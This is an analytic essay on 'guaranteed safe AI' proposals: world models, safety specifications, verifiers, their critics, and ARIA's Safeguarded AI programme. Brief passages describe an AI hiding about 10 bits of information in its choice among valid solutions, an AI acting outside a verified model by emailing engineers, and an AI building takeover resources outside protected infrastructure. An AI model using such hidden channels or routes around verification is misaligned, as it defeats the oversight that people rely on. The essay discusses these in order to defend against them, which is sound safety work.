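Designers can sometimes get the evidence earlier. If a joint heats up before it seizes, a temperature sensor turns a sudden failure into a gradual one that a score can detect. Operating many machines also helps. Among 100 machines with the same hidden fault, the first breakdown comes after about 10 steps on average, and the operator can then stop the other 99. This works only if the machines report to each other and fail independently. If a faulty update or the first icy morning affects them all at once, they may all fail before anyone can react.

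## Proposals to certify AI systems against a model of the world

Alarms and validators work while a system is running. Another proposal is to let a powerful AI system act only after somebody has proved that its actions are very unlikely to cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Its 17 authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove properties of programs.

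They argue that tests alone are too weak. For example, a self-driving car's failure rate over a million test miles may no longer apply once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model $m$ describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification $\psi$ says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier computes or bounds how well a policy $\pi$ meets the specification in the model. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation:

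$$m(s,a) \subseteq \Delta(O \times S), \qquad \psi(\pi, m) \in [0,1]$$

Apart from the observations, this is an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. The specification could be the worst-case probability that nobody gets hurt, and the system would qualify if the verifier shows this probability is at least, say, 0.999.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, using probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), using a set of possibilities. In the drone example, the gusts are a case of Bayesian uncertainty and the unknown mass is a case of Knightian uncertainty.

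They also grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column gives one way each kind could still mislead.

| Level | World model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design | Nobody notices a false assumption |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | It is confidently wrong in new situations |
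| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives weight to models that scientists have proposed | The true mechanism gets almost no weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | No expert thought of an important influence |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Facts about the starting conditions are wrong |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Few useful specifications do |

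One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### The argument for the guarantee

The guarantee rests on four premises:

1. The world model covers all the dynamics that matter for the specification.
2. The specification, stated in the model's terms, captures what people mean by safety.
3. The verifier's bound is correct, and it applies to the system that is actually in use.
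4. The system stays within the conditions that the model describes.

Therefore, the real system is safe with at least the probability that the verifier computed.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is the coverage condition from robust planning. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their definition, which requires the model to represent all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much.

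They also say that if the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is the same as the earlier bound for long runs, and using it requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which the proof doesn't supply.

### Whether a model can cover the relevant dynamics

The best-known critique, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), points out that proofs are about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to prove that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate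 only from 50 to about 40 percent.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less informative than one that predicts 37.2, but much easier to get right. For the same reason, the planner doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson considers unobtainable for most AI threats.

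This answers the complaint that every model simplifies, but someone still has to justify the 50-degree limit. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom the co-author quotes, objects that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Measurements and physics can support the limit for a machine in a closed room, but in an open environment the limit may depend on things nobody has listed.

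Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued in the discussion under Dickson's essay that the known laws of physics already describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models rest on them. A commenter answered that engineers' approximations are specific to each application, and that engineers overbuild their systems to suppress effects they cannot model well. He added that somebody who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Overbuilding also allows for a set of possibilities, but engineers know from experience how much margin to add, and they have no such experience with a new kind of system.

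Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more generally, that the world must be predictable enough to model if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous. But the AI needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, and it can correct its course along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound everything the plan might cause. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because critics can then check the assumptions, which may still be false.

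### People, living things and other software

In most environments, people are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of those behaviours.

This works well when physical limits bound what people can do. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s and can stop within half a second, and the model lets a person move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. In half a second, the person covers at most 1.5 metres and the robot at most 0.5. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it will stop before they touch, whatever the person intends. However, this rule prevents it from driving past anybody in a narrow corridor, and the guarantee fails for a child who runs at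 5 m/s, which is faster than the model allows.

No such limit is known for what a person may do after reading a text. A commenter on the co-author's reply asked how one would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allows every reaction is sound, but any message might then lead to harm, so the verifier cannot approve any message. It can approve one only if the model excludes some reactions, and nobody knows how to prove that those reactions won't occur. The co-author accepts much of this and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

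Large groups are easier to model if their members act independently. If each of a million households independently switches on an oven at six o'clock with probability 0.1, the total will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000. But if they all use the same AI assistant to charge their cars when electricity is cheapest, they act together, and a model that treats them as independent greatly understates the highest possible demand.

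In biology, the dispute is about how much a verifier would have to know. One system Dalrymple and colleagues propose would reject orders for DNA or RNA that could be used to harm human health. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

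The co-author answers that proving safety requires far less than a full simulation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable because the test is meant to be conservative.

This is a good example of replacing an impossible prediction with a bound, but the bound covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. The check also requires reliable limits on how proteins interact. A machine that refuses a fixed list of known pathogens would be much easier to verify, because it needs no model of the body. One of Dickson's critics says that he should have addressed this narrower proposal.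 The paper contains both proposals, and Dickson's objection applies to the broader one.

Other software raises a similar difficulty, even though its behaviour is determined by its code. A commenter under Dickson's essay imagines a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof that the program follows its specification doesn't rule this out. To rule it out, the verifier would need a description of every system the program might reach.

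A powerful AI also makes errors in the model more dangerous, because it searches for outputs that pass the check. If the world model is accurate on average but understates the risk of a few outputs, a wide search will tend to find them, just as a planner tends to choose routes whose success rates its model overstates. Coverage prevents this because the bound then holds for every output at once, so no amount of searching can produce a false certificate.

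### Stating what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting definition, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a robot blocks a corridor and delays a nurse, and the patient's outcome is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome would have been 0.9 if the robot had waited. The robot caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. The definition does not set the default, so whoever writes the specification has to choose it.

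This choice can be hard, as with misinformation. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context, so it isn't enough for a specification to require every statement to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once an AI optimizes against it.

The co-author responds that an engineer can specify less, by listing states the system must never enter, such as a voltage above a limit, without defining human welfare. This approach is common in control engineering and works wherever the dangerous states are known, but it gives no protection against harms missing from the list.

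### Computing a bound that applies to the real system

Dalrymple and colleagues mention proofs of a zero failure rate but also accept an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Dickson reads their proposal as promising a rate of zero. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and for strong guarantees they require at least level 8, where the verifier can report after a limited time how much it has not yet covered. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2.

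Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one takes little, and a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof. Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help in time with models and specifications. Since he wrote, AI systems have become much better at programming. Ammann (2026), in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, cites a case in which an AI system rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This progress makes the third premise easier to satisfy, but it is much weaker evidence for the first, because a model that an AI writes quickly still has to cover the real dynamics.

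A correct proof may also leave the AI some hidden influence. If a task has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, which it might use for its own purposes. The co-author therefore suggests also proving that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline. If that is too strict, the verifier could limit the number of bits.

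Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. The co-author proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device. These can show that nobody has swapped or altered a component they protect, but not that the component behaves as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

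### Staying within the modelled conditions

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to monitor the system during use and to switch to a safe backup when observations contradict the model. They would also approve the system for only a limited time, after which it would need a new certificate or move to a safe mode.

Using a monitor alongside the guarantee is consistent, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions. Another commenter on the reply disagrees, arguing that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no use for a monitor. A stronger objection, which also applies to run-time checks, is that some errors don't show up in the observations until they have caused harm.

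The co-author describes a design that makes short guarantees useful. An advanced controller runs the system, and before each step the verifier checks that a cautious backup controller could still recover over the next two steps. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. The verifier doesn't have to predict what the advanced controller will do in a year, but the long-term guarantee depends on the backup's model being right about the states from which it can recover.

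### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check a powerful AI's output against a world model before anyone used that output. ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 on theory, one of them led by Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the infra-Bayesian approach to partial models.

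According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to prepare applications. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

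ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA says that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, but that rapid progress had shown that high-risk AI would become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither cites a failure of the world models. But the change moves money from physical systems, where coverage is hardest to establish, to software, where it is easiest.

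ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It still names energy grids and supply chains as possible areas for a demonstration. The first-round projects are continuing to their scheduled end. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is working with companies to build and test applications. ARIA's account includes no error rate for the models and no guarantee for a working supply chain.

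The examples that supporters and critics cite differ in what they establish:

| Example | What the proof or model covers | What happened in reality |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a verified operating-system kernel | The software | It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter |
| Perseverance lander | Bugs in the onboard software | The landing succeeded, but no proof covered it |
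| Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot | A simulation fitted to data, with no certified error bound | The real robot beat most human players, according to the co-author |
| Pharmaceutical supply chains | Models of the processes | Development with companies is under way |
| Badings and colleagues' drone | Success for every mass in a range | They tested it only in simulation |

The kernel is the best evidence that a proof can make a real system more secure. However, the helicopter tests were of its software and did not show that the aircraft would fly safely. By contrast, the table-tennis robot used a simplified model that worked in the physical world without any guarantee.

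### The whole world or a narrow domain

The best argument that the proposal needs a model of the whole world starts from its own definition, which requires the model to include every effect that matters for the specification. If the specification is that the AI harms nobody, those effects can run through markets, software and people's decisions anywhere. A narrower certificate leaves out the danger that motivated the proposal. As one critic told Omohundro, an AI that wanted to take over could build what it needs outside the protected infrastructure.

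Supporters of the narrow version can answer that most useful specifications are local. Suppose an AI controls a regional power grid, and the proof assumes demand stays below 900 megawatts. Suppose also that demand never rises by more than 20 megawatts a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to take over. If the system switches to the backup at 800 megawatts, the backup is in control before demand can leave the modelled range, and the proof doesn't need a theory of why people use electricity. The co-author argues that many such applications, each with its own model, could protect power, water and transport, and make attacks by people or other AI systems less damaging.

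The argument for the narrow version is stronger for the grid, provided that the AI can affect the world only through the outputs that the verifier checks, and that the limits on demand hold. An AI that can also email the grid's engineers can have effects outside the model, however well the model describes the grid. And if a fault in shared software makes a million car chargers start at once, demand may pass 900 megawatts before the backup is ready.

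How much of the world the model must cover depends on what the AI can affect and what the specification requires. A controller with one output and a list of forbidden voltages may need a model of only a few physical quantities that engineers already measure. If the AI is a general assistant that talks to millions of people and writes software for them, the model must include human psychology and most of the internet. Nobody has shown how to build a model that covers those and still allows the assistant to do anything useful.
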